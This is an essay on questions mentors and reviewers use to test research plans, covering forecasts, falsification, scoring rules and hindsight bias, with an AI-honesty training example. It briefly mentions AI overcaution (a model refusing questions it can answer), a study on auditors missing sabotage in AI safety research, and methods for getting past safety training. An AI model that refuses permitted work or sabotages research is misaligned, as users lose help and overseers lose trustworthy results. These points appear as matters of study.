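# Questions mentors and reviewers use to stress-test a researcher's experimental plan

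## What an experimental plan is and who questions it

An experimental plan sets out, before the work begins, a question, the experiments meant to answer it, their cost and what the answer will be used for. Some plans run to five pages with a budget, while others are a few sentences spoken in a supervisor's office. Somebody usually questions the plan before the researcher starts, and four questions recur, though the wording varies. What result do you expect? What result would change your mind? What is the cheapest experiment that would settle the matter? If the plan works, what does it contribute?

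A researcher may answer all four questions well because they thought about how the experiment could turn out and chose it on that basis. But a researcher who chose it because a supervisor suggested it or the code already existed may give the mentor much the same answers, if they are good at explaining themselves.

### A running example

An invented example comes from empirical AI safety, where researchers run experiments on AI models to learn how the models might cause harm and how to prevent it. A researcher wants to train a language model on 5,000 examples of admitting ignorance. The model now gives confident false answers to 30% of questions on new subjects, meaning ones the examples don't cover, and the researcher hopes the training will lower that to 15%.

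The researcher's hypothesis, H, is that the model learns to admit ignorance when it is ignorant. A rival explanation, R, is that the model only becomes more cautious everywhere, declining questions it cannot answer and plenty that it can. Either could produce the same hoped-for result, a drop in confident false answers from 300 to 150 per 1,000 questions on new subjects. Users would get a more honest model if H is true, but a less useful one if R is true, despite the improved score. The researcher gives H a 60% probability, which leaves 40% for R, assuming for simplicity that exactly one of the two is true.

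A mentor would ask whether the researcher expects 15% or only hopes for it, and what figure would make them give up on H. The mentor might also ask whether something smaller than a full training run could distinguish H from R, and who would act differently once they knew the answer.

### Why the questions come before the work

The main reason is that testing ideas is slow. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah, writing as colah (2021), pointed out that it often takes months to test whether a research idea is any good, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year on their own judgment. Suppose one researcher's ideas work out 60% of the time and another's 40%, and each tests three ideas a year for five years. There is still about an 18% chance that the weaker judge will have had at least as many successes as the stronger one, so neither can learn much about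 their own judgment from results alone. Olah suggested collecting quicker, noisier verdicts on many more ideas, for example by asking a mentor's opinion.

In safety research, it may be unclear whether a plan was good even after months of work. In *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) note that much of the field's progress can't be checked automatically, for instance when the work involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet. They also think some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, so a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time.

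Judgment about experiments can be measured when feedback is fast, and AI models already have a good deal of it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts designed experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip and received a numerical score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline made up of the best human attempt on each task. By the paper's measure, it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and they fixed the problem in advance. The researcher in the example will also have a score at the end, but that score alone won't be enough to distinguish H from R.

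### Research taste, grounded judgment and rationalization

The mentor is probing what researchers call "research taste", the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Olah uses the term roughly to mean the ability to choose good problems, while Jaffe and Sherburn include designing experiments and interpreting the results. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, add knowing when to drop a line of research or change course. (MATS is a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors.) Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, in *Research Taste*, define it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. If that last definition is right, a mentor who tests taste by asking questions can fail to recognize it, because people can have a sound intuition and explain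 it badly.

Two further terms help a mentor tell the cases apart. A judgment is grounded if it depends on evidence or experience relevant to the outcome, and would have changed if that evidence had been different. Suppose the researcher's 60% comes from earlier small training runs in which models kept answering the questions they knew, and the researcher would have said 25% if those models had started refusing everything. The 60% is then grounded, though it may still be wrong.

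A rationalization is a set of reasons someone gives for a choice they have already made, when those reasons didn't lead to the choice and refuting them wouldn't change it. Suppose instead that the researcher picked the project because the lab already owned the 5,000 examples. When asked why H is likely, they cite the same small training runs. The mentor finds a bug in those runs, but the researcher thinks of another argument and leaves the 60% unchanged. Before the mentor found the bug, the two researchers could have given identical answers, and the project might be a good one in both cases. They differ in what they would have said if the evidence had been different, which doesn't come up in an ordinary conversation.

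A selection test at MATS suggests that a written answer may reveal little. To test research taste, many of the mentors choosing fellows for summer 2026 had applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that 393 people took the test. MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4 (the bottom tier averaged 34.6). Mentors put 26 of the 55 top-tier applicants on their ranked lists but only 3 of the 24 flagged applicants, who were therefore held back by the flag rather than the quality of their answers. Across all test-takers, a randomly chosen applicant whom some mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The score is thus a modest signal of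 what mentors liked, which may differ from whose research later succeeded.

### Who does the asking

Most of this questioning happens in supervision. In the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24, 63 fellows worked under 20 mentors who met them at least weekly, and the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week. MATS staff called research managers also held check-ins. Rocket and colleagues list the questions from the pilot version: how the project is going, what the main bottlenecks are, how much computing the fellow needs, and whether there is any feedback for the mentor. These are sensible questions for finding stalled projects, but they would not help identify a project that is running smoothly towards a result that cannot distinguish H from R.

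A supervisor often also decides what happens to the researcher next, such as whether they get an extension, which makes questions like "What would change your mind?" harder to answer candidly. Rocket and colleagues observe that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems to mentors who will evaluate them.

In some programmes, the questioning happens before researchers commit to a project. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, the group of mentors from the AI company Anthropic starts by pitching projects in a session, and fellows then have about a week to try projects out and reduce their risks before stating a preference. AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around proposed projects, offers project leads a template with prompts about the first step, what could go wrong, the backup plan and the least ambitious version of the project. The last prompt is similar to asking which experiment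 takes the least effort, though a small version of a project may not settle anything.

University courses do something similar. Duvenaud's *Project Proposal Grading Rubric* gives 20% of the mark for listing proposed experiments and other results and stating what a reader could learn from each. This would help in the running example, because the honest entry for "rate of confident false answers on new subjects" would be that a fall is compatible with both H and R. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, written for a course on the internal workings of AI models, advises students to ask what would change if they answered their question completely, and to look for "signs of life" in the first few hours of exploration, before they invest months.

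Grant review is more formal, and the reviewers may never meet the applicant. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) promises an initial peer review for scope and eligibility, then a review by at least three technical advisors and a short interview. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which covers a larger scheme run by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists five first-round criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's likelihood of delivering. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", after which a panel independent of the sponsor judges it. This separates the helper from the judge, which ordinary supervision does not, but the panel may learn less about the applicant's own judgment because an expert has already helped strengthen the proposal.

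Most criteria on such lists concern importance and feasibility. An exception is "construct validity" in *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines. It means how well a proposed metric captures what it is meant to measure. A reviewer applying that criterion to the running example would probably reach R within minutes, because a count of confident false answers does not measure honesty if caution alone can lower it. But Thinking Machines applies the criterion only to proposals that focus on evaluation, so a reviewer might not apply it to a plan to train a model.

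### The Heilmeier Catechism

The best-known list of questions for research plans comes from George Heilmeier, an engineer who ran DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, from 1975 to 1977. He drew up eight questions for people proposing research programmes, and the agency still uses them for every programme it considers, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. Paraphrased, they are as follows.

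| Heilmeier's question | Nearest of the four questions |
|---|---|
| What is the aim, in words free of jargon? | None; it makes the plan clear enough to question |
| How do people do this now, and where does that fall short? | What the plan contributes |
| What is new here, and why should it succeed? | What result the researcher expects, in part |
| Who would care, and what would success change? | What the plan contributes |
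| What are the risks? | None directly |
| What will it cost? | The cheapest decisive experiment, in part |
| How long will it take? | The cheapest decisive experiment, in part |
| What mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked? | What would change the researcher's mind, in part |

So the catechism covers contribution thoroughly and the other three questions partially or not at all. Proposers must give reasons for expecting success, but they don't have to estimate its probability or predict what the data will look like. They must state the plan's cost, but they don't have to look for a cheaper experiment that would do the same job. None of the catechism's eight questions covers what would change the proposer's mind, which the biophysicist John Platt had urged scientists to ask a decade earlier.

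The "exams" come closest, because a mid-term exam with a pass mark is close to a stopping threshold, a result named in advance at which the researcher will abandon or change the plan. But such an exam checks whether the project succeeded, and a project can succeed for the wrong reason. The researcher in the example could answer all eight questions fluently, name 15% on new subjects as the final exam, pass it, and still be wrong about H. The list doesn't require them to mention R, although a good programme manager might get them to discuss it under "risks". Why a project succeeded hardly matters in much of engineering, where a display works if it lights up, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what a model has learned.

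Safety funders still use Heilmeier's questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* recommends them to applicants as a way to make clear what they would concretely do. The foundation also reports that one of the most common failings of otherwise well-written proposals is that reviewers cannot see why the project would matter to society. Heilmeier's questions are well suited to addressing this problem.

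### The MATS rubric

MATS used a more detailed instrument in summer 2024. Fellows wrote a plan of about two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours, and reviewers marked it out of 100. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) divides the points like this:

- 20 for the threat model, an account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Fellows had to explain the importance, tractability and neglectedness of their proposed intervention.
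- 40 for the theory of change, the chain of steps by which a research result is supposed to lead to a benefit in the world. Graders also looked here for ways the project could fail, possible misuse of the findings, and a clear statement of key uncertainties and assumptions.
- 40 for planned activities and outputs, which had to be specific, measurable, achievable in the time and tied to a timeline. One item was how the timeline might change if the planned work was unsuccessful.

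Sixty of the 100 points therefore go mainly to what the plan contributes. A strict grader could take marks off the running example for leaving R out of its "key uncertainties", but the rubric has no line for a predicted result. Its item about unsuccessful work concerns the schedule, which the researcher could change completely without changing their opinion of H.

MATS wanted fellows to evaluate their projects critically. It also modelled the document on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and told fellows that they should learn to explain the importance of their work persuasively to funders. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when a fellow notices a weakness. Fellows also wrote the plan during the research phase, and it included a section justifying their choice of project. They had already made that choice, and it is easy to rationalize a choice after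 making it.

MATS has since replaced the 2024 rubric with others that it does not appear to have published. Fellows still usually submit a research plan midway through the programme. MATS now decides who gets a funded extension of six to twelve months based on mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the programme's milestones, which have usually included the plan (MATS, 2026).

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compared the scores with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows in the three cohorts after summer 2024. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, with 72 to 98 fellows in each cohort. The scores' correlations with later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08. The newest rubric, which was also the most ambitious in scope, agreed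 least with mentors' evaluations.

Despite these figures, the graders may still have been right. A plan's importance for reducing risk and a fellow's skill in carrying out research may be different things, and samples of this size are noisy. The mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. In its overview of the same data, MATS (2026) found that the separate ratings mostly move together as one impression of overall quality, which it attributes to a halo effect. For future cohorts, MATS advised keeping the research plan, because writing it forces fellows to think, but no longer treating the score as a substitute for the mentor's judgment.

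## Asking what result the researcher expects

In the running example, the researcher hopes that training will lower the rate of confident false answers from 30% to 15%. A mentor who asks what result the researcher expects wants to know the most likely result, which can be very different from the hoped-for one. The researcher may think 22% is more likely than 15%, and may know of several similar training runs that changed nothing. The mentor needs to know both to judge whether this run is worth doing.

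### How much a prediction commits the researcher to

Some predictions are compatible with almost any result, while others take a real risk.

| Form of prediction | In the running example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Confident false answers will become rarer | A rate of 30% or more |
| Size | The rate will fall to about 15% | A rate far from 15%, though "about" leaves open how far |
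| Range with a probability | There is an 80% chance that the rate will end between 10% and 25% | A result outside the range, weakly; many such misses, strongly |
| Named intermediate observation | The model will still answer at least 95% of the questions it now gets right | More refusals on those questions, whatever happens to the false answers |

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, looked for these forms in AI models' explanations of planned experiments. Their checklist also includes the conditions under which a change should help, a result that would refute the claim, and a counterfactual.

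Predicting only the direction of a result commits the researcher to very little, because people seldom propose a change that they expect to make things worse. The same is true of AI models. In one of the experiments by Ning and colleagues, a model stated a direction for 111 changes and predicted an improvement for 109 of them. It was right 65 times, and it would have been right 64 times if it had predicted an improvement for every change.

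A predicted size is more informative, but it leaves open what counts as a miss. Whether 19% is close enough to a predicted 15% depends partly on noise. If the true rate is 15% and the researcher tests 1,000 questions, the random choice of questions can move the measured rate by about two points either way, and retraining the model from a different random start can move it further. In the TasteVal benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human attempts measured this variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A researcher who predicts a range has to consider in advance how much variation to allow.

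### Why the researcher writes it down first

Suppose the rate comes out at 22%. A researcher who expected 15% may now remember expecting "around 20" and feel that the early evidence pointed that way. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it.

The classic demonstration is psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For all but one group, the passage ended with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what really happened. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so most of the endings were false.

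Students who saw no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkas won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The endings also changed which facts the students thought had mattered. The passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.1. This shift may be the more serious problem for a researcher, who will use the same facts to plan the next experiment. After a disappointing 22%, the researcher can start to see the one small early run that went badly as an obvious warning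 and the three that went well as flukes.

Trying to disregard the outcome doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Some change of mind after a result is reasonable. In a report on how people remember their own predictions, Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, it is reasonable to think blue somewhat more likely than before, because the draw is evidence about the urn. But they suspected that in real life such increases often do little more than make the event less surprising. With a written forecast, the researcher can compare the old probability with the new one and ask what they learned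 that justifies the difference.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiment and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. The one recorded replication of a related 1977 study, listed in FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, also succeeded, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Other researchers have reported hindsight bias in medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so the two failures give little reason to doubt that it exists, though they are a reason not to expect a bias of exactly 10.8 points in a laboratory meeting. Writing down a forecast takes only a minute or two, so even a small bias would justify it.

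Researchers who don't write their forecasts down don't find out over their careers how bad those forecasts are. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as underestimating how much one has to learn, which makes it a form of overconfidence. A researcher whose past results all seem unsurprising has no reason to predict a wider range of results next time.

### Scoring a prediction

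The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event, so lower is better. If the researcher gives an 80% chance that the rate will end below 20%, they score 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score has the useful property that honesty is the best strategy. If the researcher really believes that the probability is q but announces p, the score they should expect is

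q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what they announce, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. Suppose the researcher believes 70% but tells the mentor 95% to sound convincing. Their expected score rises from 0.21 to about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%.

For a range, Ning and colleagues use the interval score, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out in 2007. If the forecaster is 80% confident that the outcome will lie between L and U, the score is the width of the range, U − L, plus 10 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower is again better. Here are two forecasts for the running example, scored in percentage points:

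| Actual rate | Forecast of 10–25% | Forecast of 5–30% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 15 | 25 |
| 28% | 15 + 10 × 3 = 45 | 25 |
| 35% | 15 + 10 × 10 = 115 | 25 + 10 × 5 = 75 |

The vaguer forecast scores 10 points worse if the rate lands between 10% and 25%, but better if the rate falls more than one percentage point outside that range.

The multiplier is 10 because the range is meant to be an 80% range. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the score, but it also removes ten points if the outcome lies well above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side, which makes it an 80% range. For a 90% range, the multiplier would be 20.

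One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a careful forecaster can be unlucky. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the person is right, can be judged only over many forecasts, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. Suppose two people each give ten 80% ranges on unrelated questions. If one person's ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time in the long run, there is only about a 3% chance that five or fewer of the ten will contain it. If the other person's ranges contain it just 50% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that eight or more will.

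A researcher who finishes three projects a year can collect ten forecasts much sooner by also predicting smaller things, such as how long a training run will take or what a first small test will show. Ten forecasts about the same training run would be less informative, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

### When the rival predicts the same result

Suppose the researcher forecasts 10–25% and the rate comes out at 16%. This is a good forecast, and it may show that the researcher knows how such training tends to go. But it isn't evidence that the model learned to admit ignorance (H), because the rate would also fall if the model merely became more cautious (R). Suppose each explanation gives an 80% chance of a result between 10% and 25%. The researcher began with a probability of 60% for H, and after seeing a result in that range should have

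(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.6.

The probability hasn't moved, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

Before the run, a mentor can check whether the planned measurement can separate H from R by asking the researcher for two forecasts, one assuming H is true and one assuming R is. If the researcher gives the same range both times, it can't. The intermediate observation in the earlier table separates them better, because H implies that the model will keep answering the questions it now gets right, while R implies that it will start refusing many of them.

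The rival can also be a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. Perhaps each of the laboratory's last three projects of this kind halved the error it was meant to reduce. Anyone who knew that would have predicted 15%, whatever they thought about honesty in language models.

Forecasters deal with this by comparing a forecast with a naive one. They calculate skill as one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the naive forecast's error. Suppose the error rate is 30% now, the researcher predicts 15%, and the result is 16%. The researcher is off by one point, while a naive forecast of no change is off by 14, so the researcher's skill is 0.93. But if the naive forecast is that the error rate will halve as usual, it is also off by one point, and the researcher's skill is zero.

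### Does exploratory work have a prediction to give?

Some researchers object that they have nothing to predict. A person who plans to read a thousand of a model's conversations, looking for odd behaviour, doesn't know what they will find. If the mentor insists on a figure, the researcher will make one up, and may then look mainly for what they predicted.

Some evidence supports a version of this objection. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an AI agent that wrote programs for finding recurring patterns in DNA. In each round, the agent stated a hypothesis, predicted a score, wrote the code, tested it and compared the result with the prediction. Smith then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered, running each version ten times.

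Runs without the prediction step reached an average best score of 0.848, about the same as the expected best of 15 separate single attempts by the same model (0.846). The full procedure, which included the prediction step, scored lower, and a prompt with hardly any procedure scored highest, at 0.891. Ten runs per version are too few to detect small differences, but the results give no sign that predicting helped the agents find better programs.

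In Smith's task, a test took minutes and the only aim was a better score. When an idea can be tested that quickly, it makes sense to test it, and a mentor who demands a forecast for every attempt is wasting people's time. A forecast is worth asking for if a run takes three weeks, or if the score can improve for a reason nobody wanted.

Jaffe and Sherburn report weak evidence pointing the other way. They set up a version of the model Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced a large amount of text or the current experiment had finished. This version commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. It used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. It also searched the literature much more widely, which could account for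 any gain.

Researchers who are exploring usually still have some expectations, though more about the search than about what they will find. Someone exploring a thousand conversations can estimate how likely they are to find anything worth a second week of work, and what share of the conversations would look odd if nothing was wrong. "One chance in five that I find something by Friday" is a good forecast, and the researcher can easily compute its Brier score that day.

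If the researcher honestly answers "anywhere from 5% to 60%," the mentor learns that the researcher does not yet know how the system behaves. A small trial is then probably a better choice than the full run.

### How accurate people are

The evidence closest to the mentor's situation is a brief passage in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). Before each of six AI safety experiments, three or four researchers, including the person running it, tried to predict the main results, and they often failed.

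Wen, Si and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs, with five researchers on each of five topics. Each judgment took nine minutes on average.

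| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five researchers on the topic | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using the same pairs they then scored, so the 60% isn't a sign that some of the researchers had real skill. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average. The trained model's lead is also uncertain, because with 45 pairs the 95% interval around its 64.4% runs from roughly 50% to 78%.

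These results don't show how accurate experts are in general. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the same trained model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the experts might have done better on the full set too.

The task also left out most of what a researcher knows about their own plan. Participants read summaries of other people's ideas, with no early results, no familiarity with the code, and no knowledge of how similar attempts had gone in their own laboratory. They chose which idea would win but did not say by how much. This is a fair approximation of screening a stack of proposals, but a mentor who questions one researcher about one plan can ask for much more.

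Wen and colleagues report that people often picked the more mathematically complex of two ideas when it had in fact lost, an error that mentors may recognise.

*SciPredict* (2026), which covered experiments in the natural sciences, found that human experts were well calibrated about which of their predictions to trust, while AI models were badly calibrated. If this also holds in AI research, a mentor should give weight to how sure the researcher says they are, and worry less about a forecast the researcher admits is uncertain.

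### How accurate AI models are

Researchers increasingly ask an AI model whether an experiment will work, and mentors can do the same. In 2025 this would have been of little use. Wen and colleagues found that models without special training did no better than chance on their pairs of ideas, with GPT-4.1 scoring 51.9%. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so 51.9% is better than it looks. Tossing a coin separately for each order would score 25%.

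That finding is now out of date. By May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan had reported in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) that GPT-5 scored 61.1% on a similar task without additional training, while a much smaller model that they had trained on past results scored 77.1%.

The best current measurement comes from Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*. Three AI models proposed and carried out changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks. Five models, none specially trained for this, predicted the new score after seeing the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes.

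Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The weakest model, Kimi K3, scored 69% and 0.13. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, a researcher who ran only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

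All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Scaling its predictions up would be a mistake, because the slope of 0.61 behind this figure describes the average prediction for a given result, and imperfect forecasts tend to fall short of extreme results. A mentor has the prediction and wants the result, so they need the slope in the other direction, 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the mentor should expect about 0.8.

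The 82% may also overstate how well a forecaster would do on a researcher's own plan. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would cover both directions. The proposing models had to make these ideas look like good-faith research, but a forecaster might still recognise some of them. A forecaster who always recognised whether an idea was meant to raise or lower the score, and knew nothing else, would have been right about three-quarters of the time, judging by how often the ideas had the intended effect. A researcher's own plan contains few ideas that are meant to fail, so recognising them won't help there.

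Changes meant to improve the score did not reliably do so. When proposing such changes, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62%, and Kimi K3 52%. GPT-6 Astra also once proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in a dog-breed classifier, expecting the score to fall. Opus 5.5 agreed, predicting a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models are too hopeful about their own ideas, as people are often said to be. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, models rated their own ideas just 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did.

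The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether a mentor should trust Opus 5.5 over the researcher. It ran each change only once, so some of what the models failed to predict was noise. The runs lasted at most 15 minutes and every task had an agreed score. A plan to change how a language model handles what it doesn't know has neither short runs nor an agreed score.

TasteVal compares 24 human experts with 20 models on designing experiments, so the best model's lead over the experts doesn't show how well it predicts results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, and only on models. They took 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, showed each model the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, and asked it to predict the next score. They measured error relative to how much the scores had been changing from one experiment to the next.

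Forecasts that simply repeated the last score had an error of 0.608. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that, because of noise, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem and normally supplies a reliable measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to the running example, where nobody has yet settled how to measure honesty. Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts could see the scoring method when they worked, so it isn't clear how much of their advantage they would have kept without it.

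In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models each read a recent NLP paper, proposed small experiments, and forecast whether the results would pass a threshold they had set. This is close to what a mentor asks a researcher to do. Being able to read and search further before forecasting gave the models no measurable improvement over a model that saw only the paper and the written plans. This study also had no human baseline.

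### Forecasting again once the run has started

A mentor can also ask for a new forecast after the first days of a long run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked forecasters to predict the rest of each run from its first 20%, its settings and a description. They measured skill against a naive forecast that the last value seen would stay the same.

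How well this worked depended on what the run measured. Many runs track loss, a measure of a model's error that tends to fall smoothly. On these runs, the strongest AI models reached a skill score of about 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 for a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment. Curves are much noisier in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and there the best AI model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program. On runs that members of the public had uploaded, often with sparse records, the best AI model scored only 0.31.

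None of the forecasters reliably predicted which runs would fail. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the AI models caught fewer than half of the failures. A promising first fifth of a run therefore gives little reassurance, and the researcher still needs to watch the rest.

Knowing what was about to change made a large difference to predictions. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of small language models in which one code change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early loss curves could not show its effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time would have been right in 46% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase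 was 0.116.

When Zhao and colleagues added the full curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. Letting the models run code and search the literature mostly helped little. If people are similar, a mentor who hears a prediction of "about 15%" should ask which earlier runs it is based on. A researcher who can't name any would probably improve the prediction more by looking up three related runs than by thinking longer.

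## Asking what result would change the researcher's mind

From a forecast, a mentor learns what the researcher thinks will happen, but not what the researcher would conclude if something else happened. The biophysicist John Platt thought that attention to this second matter was what made some sciences move faster than others. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because people in those fields kept going through the same steps:

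1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry it out in a way that gives a clean result.
4. Start again with the possibilities that remain.

Platt condensed this into what he called "The Question", which asks what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis or what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove.

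In the running example, the first form has a good answer. If the trained model stopped answering questions it knows, that would count heavily against H (honesty about ignorance). The second form reveals a weakness in the plan. A training run that measures only confident false answers could disprove the idea that such training does nothing, which is worth knowing, but it couldn't disprove R (general caution). The second form works better for researchers who chose the experiment first, perhaps because they already had the data.

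Platt also borrowed advice from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who urged scientists to work with several hypotheses at once because people with only one grow attached to it, as parents do to a child. A researcher with several hypotheses can more easily say what result would disprove one of them.

Platt suggested asking The Question silently, since he expected many eminent scientists to be furious if they heard it aloud. He also thought funders should back people who could answer it. He supported this with examples from the history of science, but didn't compare the later careers of people who could and couldn't answer.

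### From disproof to degrees of belief

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. General relativity was falsifiable because it predicted a different shift in starlight passing the sun than Newtonian mechanics did. When Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, the result had to contradict at least one of the theories. Popper thought psychoanalysis was not falsifiable because it could explain opposite actions. A psychoanalyst could say that a man drowned a child because of repression, and that another man risked his life to save one because of sublimation.

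Strict falsification seldom fits an experiment on an AI model. Even if H is true, the training might have the side effect of making the model refuse some questions it knows. A bad result then makes H less likely without disproving it. Popper would not have accepted this way of talking, because he denied that evidence can make a theory likely to be true. But a researcher who is willing to put a probability on H can calculate how far each result should move it:

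odds on H after the result = odds on H before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if H is true than if R is. The researcher's odds on H start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

### Two tests of the same hypothesis

Suppose the researcher could run either of two tests on the trained model. Test 1 checks whether the model still answers at least 95% of the questions it now gets right. The researcher thinks the chance of a pass is 0.8 if H is true. If R is true, the chance is still 0.2, because mild caution might leave most of those answers unchanged. Test 2 checks only whether confident false answers become rarer, and the chance of a pass is 0.8 under H and 0.7 under R.

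| | Test 1: known questions | Test 2: false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if H is true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a pass if R is true | 0.2 | 0.7 |
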